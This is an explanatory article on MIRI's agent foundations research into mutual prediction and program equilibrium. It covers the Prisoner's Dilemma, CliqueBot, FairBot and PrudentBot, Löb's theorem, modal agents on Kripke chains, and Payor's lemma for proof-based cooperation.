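# How agents can predict each other without reasoning in a circle: reflective stability and mutual modelling in MIRI's agent foundations research

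## Why agents that predict each other can reason in a circle

Mutual modelling happens when two or more agents each predict the others, who are predicting them in turn. An agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Poker players model each other, and so do buyers and sellers, but they mostly guess and give up after a step or two. If Ann and Bob could predict each other accurately, and each one's choice depended on that prediction, then a full prediction of Bob would have to contain a prediction of Ann, which would have to contain a prediction of Bob. Such reasoning may go on forever, or it may return to its starting point and contradict it.

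Since about 2013, researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, have looked for agents that avoid this circular reasoning. The work is part of what they call agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason and choose well. They wanted agents that model one another consistently, cooperate when it benefits them, and would not choose to rewrite themselves. Both the problem and the first attempts to solve it came from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

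### Games, equilibrium and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as a set of players, a set of available actions for each player, and a utility function for each player, which assigns every outcome a number according to how much that player likes it. A strategy is a player's way of choosing an action. In a game where everyone moves once and at the same time, a strategy may be a single action, or it may be mixed, which means that the player randomises, for instance with a 60% chance of one action and a 40% chance of another. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

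The Prisoner's Dilemma is the game in which this idea gives its most uncomfortable result. Ann and Bob each either cooperate or defect. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Ann cooperates with probability p and Bob, independently, with probability q. Weighting her four possible payoffs by their probabilities gives

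2pq − p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q + 0(1 − p)(1 − q).

When one multiplies this out, the terms in pq cancel, and Ann's expected payoff is 3q − p. Bob's cooperation is worth 3 to her, and her own costs her 1, whatever Bob does. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the game in nearly these terms to Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*: each player can take one dollar or hand the other player three. (Subtract 1 from every payoff in that version and the result is the table above.)

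Because p appears only with a minus sign, Ann does best by setting it to zero, and Bob does best by setting q to zero for the same reason. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. It gives each player 0, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 2. Ann doesn't need to predict Bob, because defecting is better for her whatever he does.

Prediction starts to matter if q can depend on p. If Bob can tell what sort of player Ann is and responds to it, her willingness to cooperate may raise his. By the formula, she then gains from raising p whenever q rises by more than a third as much. So Ann can gain a lot from being predictable, provided that Bob predicts her accurately and acts on his prediction in the right way. The same holds for Bob, so each needs to predict the other.

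### A simulation that never ends

The obvious way to predict a computer program is to run it. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament in which every player is a program and receives its opponent's program as data. (Howard's payoffs differ slightly from those above, but the ordering is the same.) An entrant could simulate what its opponent would do when given the entrant's own program, then choose a reply.

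This works against a program that always defects, but fails against another program built on the same plan. Program A begins by running B on A's code. B begins by running A on B's code, that copy of A begins by running B again, and so on. No level ever returns an answer to the level above it, so neither program makes a move.

Howard's tournament would have needed a time limit, and the paper considers the consequences. A program on a fast computer can finish simulating one on a slow computer and then play whatever move it predicts the slow one will play. The slow program does best to cooperate, because the fast one will match its move. But for any program that can simulate N steps, another can simulate more, so the hierarchy has no top. This approach also doesn't help two programs that are allowed the same number of steps, because neither can simulate the other's whole run, including the part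 in which the other simulates it.

A consistent answer can exist despite the regress. Suppose two programs each copy the move they expect from the other. If both expect cooperation, both cooperate, and their predictions come true. The same is true if both expect defection. A set of predictions that comes true when every agent acts on it is a fixed point. This pair of programs has two fixed points, but the programs can't reach either by simulating each other.

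### A prediction that refutes itself

Other games have no fixed point, at least when the players are deterministic. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) illustrate this in *Reflective Oracles* with the game of Matching Pennies. Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar if the choices match, and Bob wins a dollar if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power. Suppose also that each knows the exact state of the world when it starts deliberating, including the other's code, and uses this knowledge to predict the other correctly. Since Ann is deterministic, the state of the world already settles whether she will play heads or tails.

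1. Suppose that Ann plays heads.
2. Bob predicts this and plays tails, which wins for him.
3. Ann predicts Bob's tails and plays tails too, so as to match.
4. But Ann was supposed to play heads.

Supposing that Ann plays tails also leads to a contradiction. Bob predicts tails and plays heads, Ann predicts that and plays heads, and the supposition is false again. Ann's program has to play either heads or tails, and each contradicts the assumption that both players predict perfectly and act on their predictions, so that assumption must be false. More computing power would not help, because no correct pair of definite predictions exists to compute.

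This has the form of the liar paradox, a sentence that is false if true and true if false. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to drawing a map of a road still under construction when the builders will look at the map and build the road to prove it wrong. The map is part of the world it describes, so the road that gets built depends on the map.

Game theory's standard solution is the mixed strategy. If Bob plays heads with probability y, Ann matches him with probability y if she plays heads and 1 − y if she plays tails. She is indifferent only when y is one half, and Bob is likewise indifferent only when Ann plays heads with probability one half. So the only Nash equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin. Each can then predict the other as well as anyone could, but neither can exploit the prediction "heads with probability one half".

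This does not explain how the players reach an equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues object that classical game theory treats players as special by starting from a complete list of them. They argue that real players are physical objects, no more fundamental than rocks or clouds, and that an agent would have to find and model them along with the rest of its surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agents' picture of the world is consistent in equilibrium simply because it is given to them. Most of MIRI's work on the subject has been a search for a procedure by which each agent could arrive, from its own point of view, at the mutually consistent predictions that make up an equilibrium.

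### Binmore's diagnosis, and why an oracle does not help

The economist Ken Binmore identified the difficulty much earlier. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) treated the players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which exchange their Gödel numbers before play begins. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a program's entire text, so the players are in effect exchanging source code. In the passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore grants that a universal Turing machine, one able to run any other, can predict an opponent whose design it knows in every detail, but says it cannot predict perfectly and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". A spectator can run both programs and report what happens because neither program depends on the spectator, but a player's own move is one of the things its opponent responds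 to. Binmore concluded that perfect rationality, in this sense, is an ideal that no machine attains.

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can correctly determine whether any ordinary program will ever stop, which no ordinary program can do in every case. A player with a halting oracle could predict any ordinary program without getting stuck in its loops. But if the opponent has the oracle too, the opponent is no longer an ordinary program, and the oracle does not in general cover programs that consult it.

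Going up a level only moves the problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe a hierarchy in which machines of type B can answer questions about type A, machines of type C can answer questions about types A and B, and no type can answer questions about itself. The obstacle is again the liar paradox. If a device always gave a definite, correct answer about programs that use it, one could write a program that asks the device whether the program itself will return 0 or 1 and then returns the other number, making the device's answer wrong. Two players of Matching Pennies who used such a device to predict each other would produce the same contradiction.

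### How a program can have its own code

All of this assumes that a program can access both its opponent's code and its own. It can receive the opponent's code as input. Getting its own code looks harder, because a program that contained a complete copy of itself, plus anything else, would have to be longer than itself.

A technique called quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, gets round this. The program stores a copy of only its first part, which contains instructions for using the stored text twice, once as the instructions and once as the stored text. In Howard's English example, the instructions tell the reader to check that a proposed text opens with a certain passage and then repeats it in quotation marks. The passage, which is the text of the instructions themselves, follows in quotation marks. Howard also wrote this as a BASIC program, with 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines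 of data that hold the text of the instructions, and a final line to mark the end. It runs through its data twice, comparing them first with the instruction lines of the program it is inspecting and then with that program's data lines. If everything matches, it prints "Same Program".

The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that any program can be written as though it had access to its own source code. Fallenstein and colleagues note that the same technique also yields two programs that each have access to the other's code. Trouble therefore comes from what a program does with the code, not from self-reference itself.

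### Superrationality

The oldest argument for cooperating in a single Prisoner's Dilemma concerns rational players rather than programs. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport proposed it in 1966, though he did not press it hard, and Douglas Hofstadter popularized it in *Scientific American* in 1983 as superrationality. In Howard's account, both players are completely rational and know everything about the situation, including that the other is rational. Ann can infer that Bob is much like her and in the same position, so he will reach whatever conclusion she does, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Then q equals p, the payoff 3q − p becomes 2p, and the best choice is p = 1.

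Whether this is a good argument depends on whether Ann may treat q as changing with p. Those who accept it say that only two outcomes are possible, both cooperating or both defecting, and that Ann should pick the better one. Those who reject it say that Ann's similarity to Bob is evidence about his choice but gives her no control over it, so she still gives up 1 by cooperating. Hofstadter held a contest on the question, and by Howard's account most entrants seemed to take the second view and defected. Demski and Garrabrant treat the case of two robots with the same code and the same experiences as an open problem. They write that whether one robot should act as though it controls both depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

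Binmore objected on more practical grounds that a player must be able to cope with opponents who do not reason as he does. Otherwise he resembles the bridge expert who usually loses, explains that his own play was correct, and blames the others for not playing correctly too. Superrationality covers play against an opponent who reasons exactly as the player does, but it gives little guidance on how to recognise such an opponent or how to play against anyone else.

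The idea extends beyond symmetric games. Fourny (2017) worked out an equilibrium for players who predict each other correctly in all possible worlds, in games where no player is indifferent between two outcomes. On symmetric games, it agrees with Hofstadter's solution. When the equilibrium exists, it is unique, and no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. However, it does not always exist, and it assumes perfect prediction.

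### Recognition by source code: McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz

Howard wanted to keep Rapoport's conclusion without relying on rationality, which seemed to have no settled meaning outside games of pure conflict. In his version, each player knows the other's program, rather than knowing that the other is rational. Howard credits the idea to Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. Howard proposed a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Just before going to print, he discovered that the economist Preston McAfee had described the same program in an unpublished 1984 paper.

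Howard called the strategy MIRROR, but researchers in and around MIRI came to call it CliqueBot, a name from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). In Howard's example, five copies of it enter a tournament with five programs that always defect, and each program plays every other program once. Under Howard's payoffs, each defector ends with 9 points and each CliqueBot with 13. With the payoffs in the table above, the scores would be 0 and 8.

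One could object that two identical programs are really one individual, so no game takes place between them. Howard replied that the programs need not be entirely identical. Each could check only the subroutine that the other uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the rest of their code could differ in any way.

Sixteen years later Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the setting its general form. Start with any game. Instead of choosing actions, each player i submits a program p_i from a set of allowed programs. The programs can read one another's text, and each outputs an action or a probability distribution over actions. Write U_i(p_1, …, p_n) for the expected payoff to player i when the submitted programs are p_1 to p_n. These programs form a program equilibrium if, for every player i, there is no other program p_i′ such that

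U_i(p_1, …, p_i′, …, p_n) > U_i(p_1, …, p_i, …, p_n).

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium between people who choose programs to play for them. Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, which guarantees that they halt. They compare each other's code as text and never run it, so they cannot start an endless regress of simulating each other.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium. If both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If Ann submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so Bob's CliqueBot defects and q is 0. Ann's payoff is then 3 · 0 − p, which is at most 0. She loses at least 2 by switching, and by symmetry so does Bob. The same method sustains many other outcomes, both in this game and in others.

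Tennenholtz proved that cooperation is one of the equilibria when programs can read each other, though it is not one when players choose their actions directly. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If both players submit a program that always defects, neither can gain by changing theirs, because no program they could submit would make the other's cooperate.

### One extra space

Suppose Ann and Bob both submit CliqueBot, but Bob types an extra space in the middle of a line. The space has no effect on how his program runs. However, each program compares the two texts, finds a difference and defects. Ann and Bob get 0 each, the same as if nobody had thought of CliqueBot.

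Howard saw immediately that a population of such programs would split into types that cooperate within a type but not across types, however small the differences. Oesterheld gave Filan another example, in which one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) calls the CliqueBot equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice", and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on an exact text. Programs written at different times by people who never meet are a harder case, and probably a more common one.

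A natural fix is to compare the programs' behaviour instead of their text. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) considered a program that cooperates if its opponent's program behaves the same way as itself. They point out that this condition is undecidable, meaning that no program can check it correctly in every case. Comparing overall behaviour is also the wrong test because, as Filan observed, two CliqueBots with different texts behave differently, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. Ann's program only needs to predict whether Bob's program will cooperate with it in this game. But Bob's program may be trying to make the same prediction about Ann's, which makes the reasoning circular again. CliqueBot avoided this only because it didn't try to predict what its opponent would do.

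### Cooperation by fiat

CliqueBot could cooperate with more programs if it were given a list of approved ones. Barasz and colleagues considered this and found it unsatisfying, because it "takes a predefined circle of mutual cooperators as given". Someone else, not the program, has already worked out which programs deserve cooperation.

Cooperation by fiat is cooperation secured by stipulation. Superrationality assumes that the agents reason identically, and CliqueBot requires its partner to be a copy. In a third variety, a game has several fixed points, as with the two programs that copy each other's expected move, and an outsider picks the good one for the players. These approaches are not mistakes, and a community of exact copies would do well with CliqueBot, but each assumes part of what a theory of cooperation ought to explain.

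The aim is an agent whose cooperation depends on what its opponent does, not on how the opponent's code is written. Oesterheld told Filan that the literature has many programs that seem more robust than CliqueBot, but no agreed formal definition of robustness. He said a game theorist who came to see his work at a conference found the lack of a definition strange. It is not obvious, for example, how severely to treat an opponent who cooperates 95% of the time.

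An agent that cooperates with programs written differently from itself must still avoid being exploited. Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back. Looser tests for whether an opponent will cooperate often fail. Oesterheld recalled to Filan that in an early tournament between programs that could read each other's code, many entrants searched the opponent's code for particular words. He thought the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

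The agent's way of reasoning should also be reflectively stable, meaning that the agent would choose to keep it if it could rewrite itself. A CliqueBot that faces its own copy has no reason to change. But one that faces a CliqueBot with an extra space in its text would do better to add the space to its own, because it would then get a payoff of 2 instead of 0. By the same reasoning, its opponent would do better to delete the space. If both rewrite themselves at once, they swap texts and keep defecting, unless each can predict what the other is about to do.

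## Cooperation by proof: FairBot and PrudentBot, from 2013

If two programs each try to predict the other by running its code, they start a regress. A program can instead prove a theorem about what the other will do. For example, anyone who reads the instruction "print 2 + 2" can prove that it prints 4 without running it, and the same method applies to longer code, with longer proofs. A proof is finite, so checking one always finishes.

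FairBot, a program built on this idea, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Barasz and colleagues worked out its theory at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, and one of them, LaVictoire, announced a preprint on the forum LessWrong that year. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) credits the central result to an unpublished 2012 draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

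When two FairBots meet, each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, but the other's move depends on its own search for a proof about the first. It looks equally consistent for both to find proofs and cooperate, which would make the proofs correct, or for both to find none and defect. Both do find proofs and cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

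### What arithmetic can prove about its own proofs

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since any text can be encoded as a number, called its Gödel number, PA can also express statements about programs, such as "this program outputs C when given that one". Proofs are texts, so "PA has a proof of φ" is also a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians write as □φ. This sentence can be used inside a PA proof, whereas PA ⊢ φ is a statement about PA, meaning that PA proves φ. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and ¬ means "not", so ¬□⊥ says that PA is consistent. The symbol → means "if … then", ↔ means "if and only if", and ∧ means "and".

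The study of the box is called provability logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces it to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and to Löb's work in the 1950s. Three rules do most of the work:

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The list does not include □φ → φ, "if PA proves φ, then φ is true". Most people who trust PA believe this for every φ, and one might expect PA to prove it. Löb's theorem shows that PA can do so only where it is no help:

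**If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.**

Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction. This result will matter for PrudentBot.

James Payor, in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, gives a short proof of Löb's theorem. Assume that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. By the same trick that gives a program its own code, there is a sentence X for which PA proves X ↔ □(X → φ). PA can then prove each of these lines:

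1. X → (□X → □φ), because X amounts to □(X → φ), and rule 2 splits the box.
2. X → □X, by rule 3, because X is equivalent to a sentence that begins with a box.
3. X → □φ, from lines 1 and 2.
4. X → φ, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. □(X → φ), by applying rule 1 to line 4.
6. X, because line 5 is what X amounts to.
7. φ, from lines 4 and 6.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Write FB(Y) = C for "FairBot cooperates with Y". FairBot's definition is then

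FB(Y) = C exactly when PA ⊢ [Y(FB) = C].

As it stands, FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, which no real program could finish. Later researchers limited the length of the proofs.

Let Ann and Bob submit FairBots that they wrote separately. Let A be the sentence "Ann's program cooperates with Bob's" and B the sentence "Bob's program cooperates with Ann's". Barasz and colleagues argue as follows:

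1. PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, and PA can verify this by inspecting the code.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two halves of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both sentences contains a proof of each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each search finds the proof it is looking for, and both programs do cooperate.

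Line 4 contains the circle that caused trouble in the previous section: if there is a proof that both programs cooperate, both will. Such a conditional doesn't normally establish that the proof exists. But by Löb's theorem, if PA can prove the conditional, it can also prove that both cooperate. No step requires running either program or working out what Ann's program predicts that Bob's will predict. The proof is self-fulfilling, since its conclusion is true only because both programs act on it.

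The theorem can also lead to mutual defection. If two programs each cooperate by default and defect exactly when they can prove that the other defects, they defect against each other. The proof is the same five lines with "defects" in place of "cooperates". FairBots cooperate with each other because their rule makes cooperation the action that requires a proof.

The argument that FairBot is unexploitable is shorter:

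1. Suppose FairBot cooperates with some program Y.
2. By FairBot's definition, PA ⊢ [Y(FB) = C].
3. PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences.
4. So Y cooperates with FairBot.

Only line 3 goes beyond the definition, and few mathematicians doubt it. It follows that two FairBots form a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2. The only higher payoff is 3, for defecting against a cooperator, and no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

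CliqueBot reaches an equilibrium with the same payoffs, but an extra space in one copy's source code breaks it. FairBots cooperate with each other even if they are written in different languages or laid out differently, because the proof uses only line 1. They can even search for proofs in different systems. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent will cooperate with one using PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but PA's proof of A ∧ B is valid in both.

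### Modal agents and the chain of worlds

FairBot belongs to a family that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent chooses its action using a fixed formula about what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour, either against itself or against certain simpler modal agents. The formula must be fully modalized, meaning that every mention of the opponent's behaviour is inside a box. An agent that refers to no simpler agents has rank 0, one that refers to agents of rank 0 has rank 1, and so on. FairBot, CooperateBot (which always cooperates) and DefectBot (which always defects) all have rank 0. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two opponents differently when their texts differ but their behaviour is the same.

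When two modal agents meet, their formulas refer to each other, so their moves must form a fixed point. In the previous section, two programs that copied each other's expected move had two fixed points, and players of Matching Pennies had none. Neither problem can arise with modal agents. Benja Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* explains that if every self-reference stands inside a box, a fixed point exists, a computer program can find it, and all fixed points are provably equivalent.

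The search uses a chain of imaginary worlds, numbered 0, 1, 2 and upwards, instead of proofs. Logicians call such a chain a Kripke frame. □φ holds at a world exactly when φ holds at every earlier world. World 0 has no earlier worlds, so every sentence that begins with a box holds there, including □⊥. This means that in world 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. World 0 isn't the real world, but it can't be ruled out within PA because, by Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove that it is consistent.

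Let PA+1 be PA together with the axiom ¬□⊥, that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds to this the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on up. For sentences about matches between modal agents, the chain works like this:

- PA proves a sentence if it holds at every world.
- PA+1 proves it if it holds at every world from 1 upwards, and PA+n if it holds from n upwards.
- The sentence is really true if it holds at every world from some point on.

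Every match settles in this way. A sentence □φ can change only once along the chain, from true to false, because one failure of φ makes □φ false at all later worlds. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses this to show that a modal agent's move can change only finitely many times, since its formula contains finitely many boxes. LaVictoire and colleagues published a Haskell program that calculates the outcome for any two modal agents.

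FairBot cooperates at a world if its opponent cooperates with it at every earlier world. Its matches against itself and DefectBot are easy to fill in by hand:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **DefectBot against FairBot** | D | D | D | D |
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |

In the first row, FairBot cooperates at world 0 because there is no earlier world where its opponent could have defected. At world 1 it finds cooperation at world 0, so it cooperates again, and the same reasoning puts a C at every later world. This also shows that PA proves the cooperation. Mutual defection never begins because FairBot cooperates at world 0.

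Against DefectBot, FairBot still cooperates at world 0, but at world 1 it finds DefectBot's earlier defection and defects from there on, so the real outcome is mutual defection. The C at world 0 is correct. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an article in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, shows that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly if □⊥ is true. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. So PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, although PA+1 can.

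### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, though it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, though that isn't obvious, since most people would think well of someone who returned unconditional kindness. They reply that this intuition comes from imagining CooperateBot as a person. Someone with a cold can be described as playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against the virus, in which the person "cooperates" by going out and infecting others, and the virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. FairBot also fails Binmore's test, that a rational player should be able to exploit bad play.

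Their answer is PrudentBot. It cooperates with Y exactly when both of these hold:

1. PA ⊢ [Y(PrudentBot) = C].
2. PA+1 ⊢ [Y(DefectBot) = D].

The first condition is the same as FairBot's, so PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason. The second is meant to pick out opponents that do not cooperate unconditionally. On the chain, PrudentBot cooperates at a world if Y cooperates with it at every earlier world and Y defects against DefectBot at every earlier world except world 0. The exception for world 0 comes from using PA+1.

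| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against PrudentBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **CooperateBot against DefectBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | D | D |

The first row is the same as FairBot's. The second row depends on it, because PrudentBot checks how its copy treats DefectBot. The copy defects from world 1 onwards, as PrudentBot requires, so PrudentBot cooperates with itself at every world. CooperateBot passes the first check but fails the second. At world 2, PrudentBot finds that CooperateBot cooperated with DefectBot at world 1, so PrudentBot defects from then on.

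Suppose now that the second check ran in PA, like the first. World 0 would no longer be an exception.

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakened PrudentBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **Weakened PrudentBot against itself** | C | D | D | D |

At world 1 the weakened program defects against its copy because the copy cooperated with DefectBot at world 0. The copy would pass the check only if PA could prove that it defects against DefectBot. That requires a proof that PA never proves DefectBot cooperates, which PA can't give without proving its own consistency. FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, so the weakened program would defect against FairBot too. The real PrudentBot runs the check in PA+1, which has PA's consistency as an axiom, and it cooperates with both its copy and FairBot.

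Each entry below is the payoff to the program on the left when it plays the program at the top:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

No program in the table does better than PrudentBot in any column. Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent of rank 0, which looks only at how its opponent treats it, can't match PrudentBot in cooperating with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. If PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates with it at every world, just as CooperateBot does. The agent therefore can't tell the two apart and must cooperate with both. To treat them differently, an agent has to examine how they behave towards a third party, as PrudentBot does with its test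 against DefectBot.

### Why no modal agent is best against everyone

Arbital's claim that PrudentBot dominates FairBot holds for the four opponents in the table but not in general. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents behave differently against some modal opponent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So no modal agent can do at least as well as every other against all opponents.

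TrollBot is the paper's example of a perverse opponent, one that cooperates with Y exactly when PA proves that Y cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against it, while FairBot, PrudentBot and every other agent that defects against DefectBot get at most 0. Every agent therefore loses something against either DefectBot or TrollBot. The paper says nobody should expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, so one could dismiss it as a curiosity.

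It is harder to dismiss WaitFairBot, which wants the same thing as FairBot but is slower to commit. There is one version for each whole number K:

WaitFairBot_K(Y) = C exactly when ¬□^(K+1)⊥ ∧ □(¬□^K⊥ → [Y(WaitFairBot_K) = C]),

where □^K stands for K boxes in a row. On the chain, WaitFairBot_K defects at worlds 0 to K whatever its opponent does. After that it cooperates at a world if its opponent has cooperated at every earlier world from K onwards. Until world K it therefore looks exactly like DefectBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on doing so by some particular world, and if K is larger than that, the agent is already defecting when WaitFairBot_K first checks. WaitFairBot_K then keeps defecting, and so does the agent. A more patient agent could cooperate with this version, but a version with a larger K would defeat it too. Every modal agent that protects itself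 from DefectBot will thus miss some chances to cooperate.

PrudentBot has this problem even with a close relative of FairBot. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA ignores what its opponent does at world 0, so its row against DefectBot is C, C, D, D. PrudentBot's second check requires a D at world 1, so the two defect against each other. The ordinary FairBot cooperates with the PA+1 FairBot and gets 2. Running PrudentBot's second check in PA+2 would fix this case, and Barasz and colleagues recommend PA+n for a much larger n, because PrudentBot would then cooperate with more agents and be no less safe. But for any fixed n, PrudentBot still fails to cooperate with FairBots that search in systems at least as strong as PA+n.

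Whether an agent is unexploitable also depends on which opponents are considered. JustBot cooperates with Y exactly when PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents can't distinguish it from FairBot. An ordinary program can easily exploit it by cooperating only with opponents whose source code is identical to that FairBot's and defecting against everyone else.

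Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma the limits are more severe. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers Matching Pennies between players who each submit a modal agent. For any finite set of modal agents on one side, some modal agent on the other side beats them all. At each world, this agent plays the winning reply to its opponent's move at the previous world, so once the opponent's move stops changing, it wins from the next world on. Choosing a modal agent at random hardly helps, because for any probability below 1, some opposing agent wins with at least that probability. This version of the game has no Nash equilibrium, but one exists if the agents themselves can toss coins.

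The same post changes the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs to 10 for defecting against a cooperator, 0 for the exploited cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium, with 2 each, but the players would prefer a lottery over who exploits whom, which gives each an average of 5. The post constructs an equilibrium that achieves this, though it has to mix agents of unlimited rank. An unexploitable agent could never take part, so refusing ever to be exploited is not always in a player's interest.

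Barasz and colleagues left open whether some weaker standard of optimality might match what people mean by a correct decision. In a later comment on Arbital's article, a researcher close to MIRI's work judged that the evidence was against any such standard being deeply useful.

### Payor's lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a contrived sentence X that has nothing to do with the game, and it is hard to imagine a player reasoning that way. In 2023 Andrew Critch publicised a result of Payor's that does without it:

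**If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.**

Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma's assumption is that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true of any sentence x.
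2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by rules 1 and 2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), by applying rule 1 to line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof doesn't use rule 3, and its only self-referential sentences are the players' own definitions. It also works for a group of any size. If each member cooperates if it proves □x → x, the assumption in line 3 holds, and everyone cooperates.

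Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* adapts the idea to individual players. Ann's program cooperates if it can prove □A → B, meaning that Bob's program will cooperate if there is a proof that Ann's does. If Bob's program is an ordinary FairBot, □A → B is true by definition, so Ann's program proves it immediately and cooperates. PA can verify that Ann's program cooperates, so Bob's FairBot finds a proof of this and cooperates too.

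Two programs of Payor's kind also cooperate with each other. Bob's program cooperates if it can prove □B → A. Any proof of A also gives a proof of □B → A, since a conditional is true whenever its second half is. So □A implies B, which is what Ann's program has to prove in order to cooperate. The same reasoning works for Bob's program. A player might actually think, "If he can tell that I'll cooperate, he will have what he needs to cooperate himself."

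### Whether the two kinds of FairBot differ

Payor hoped that these constructions would go beyond Löb's theorem, but conceded at the end of the post that the core mechanism "really does echo" it. The 2026 forum post *Is there only one FairBot* made the reason clearer. If P stands for "this program cooperates" and Q for "its opponent cooperates", the original FairBot satisfies P ↔ □Q and Payor's satisfies P ↔ □(□P → Q). The 2026 post shows that if PA proves either formula for a given P and Q, it also proves the other.

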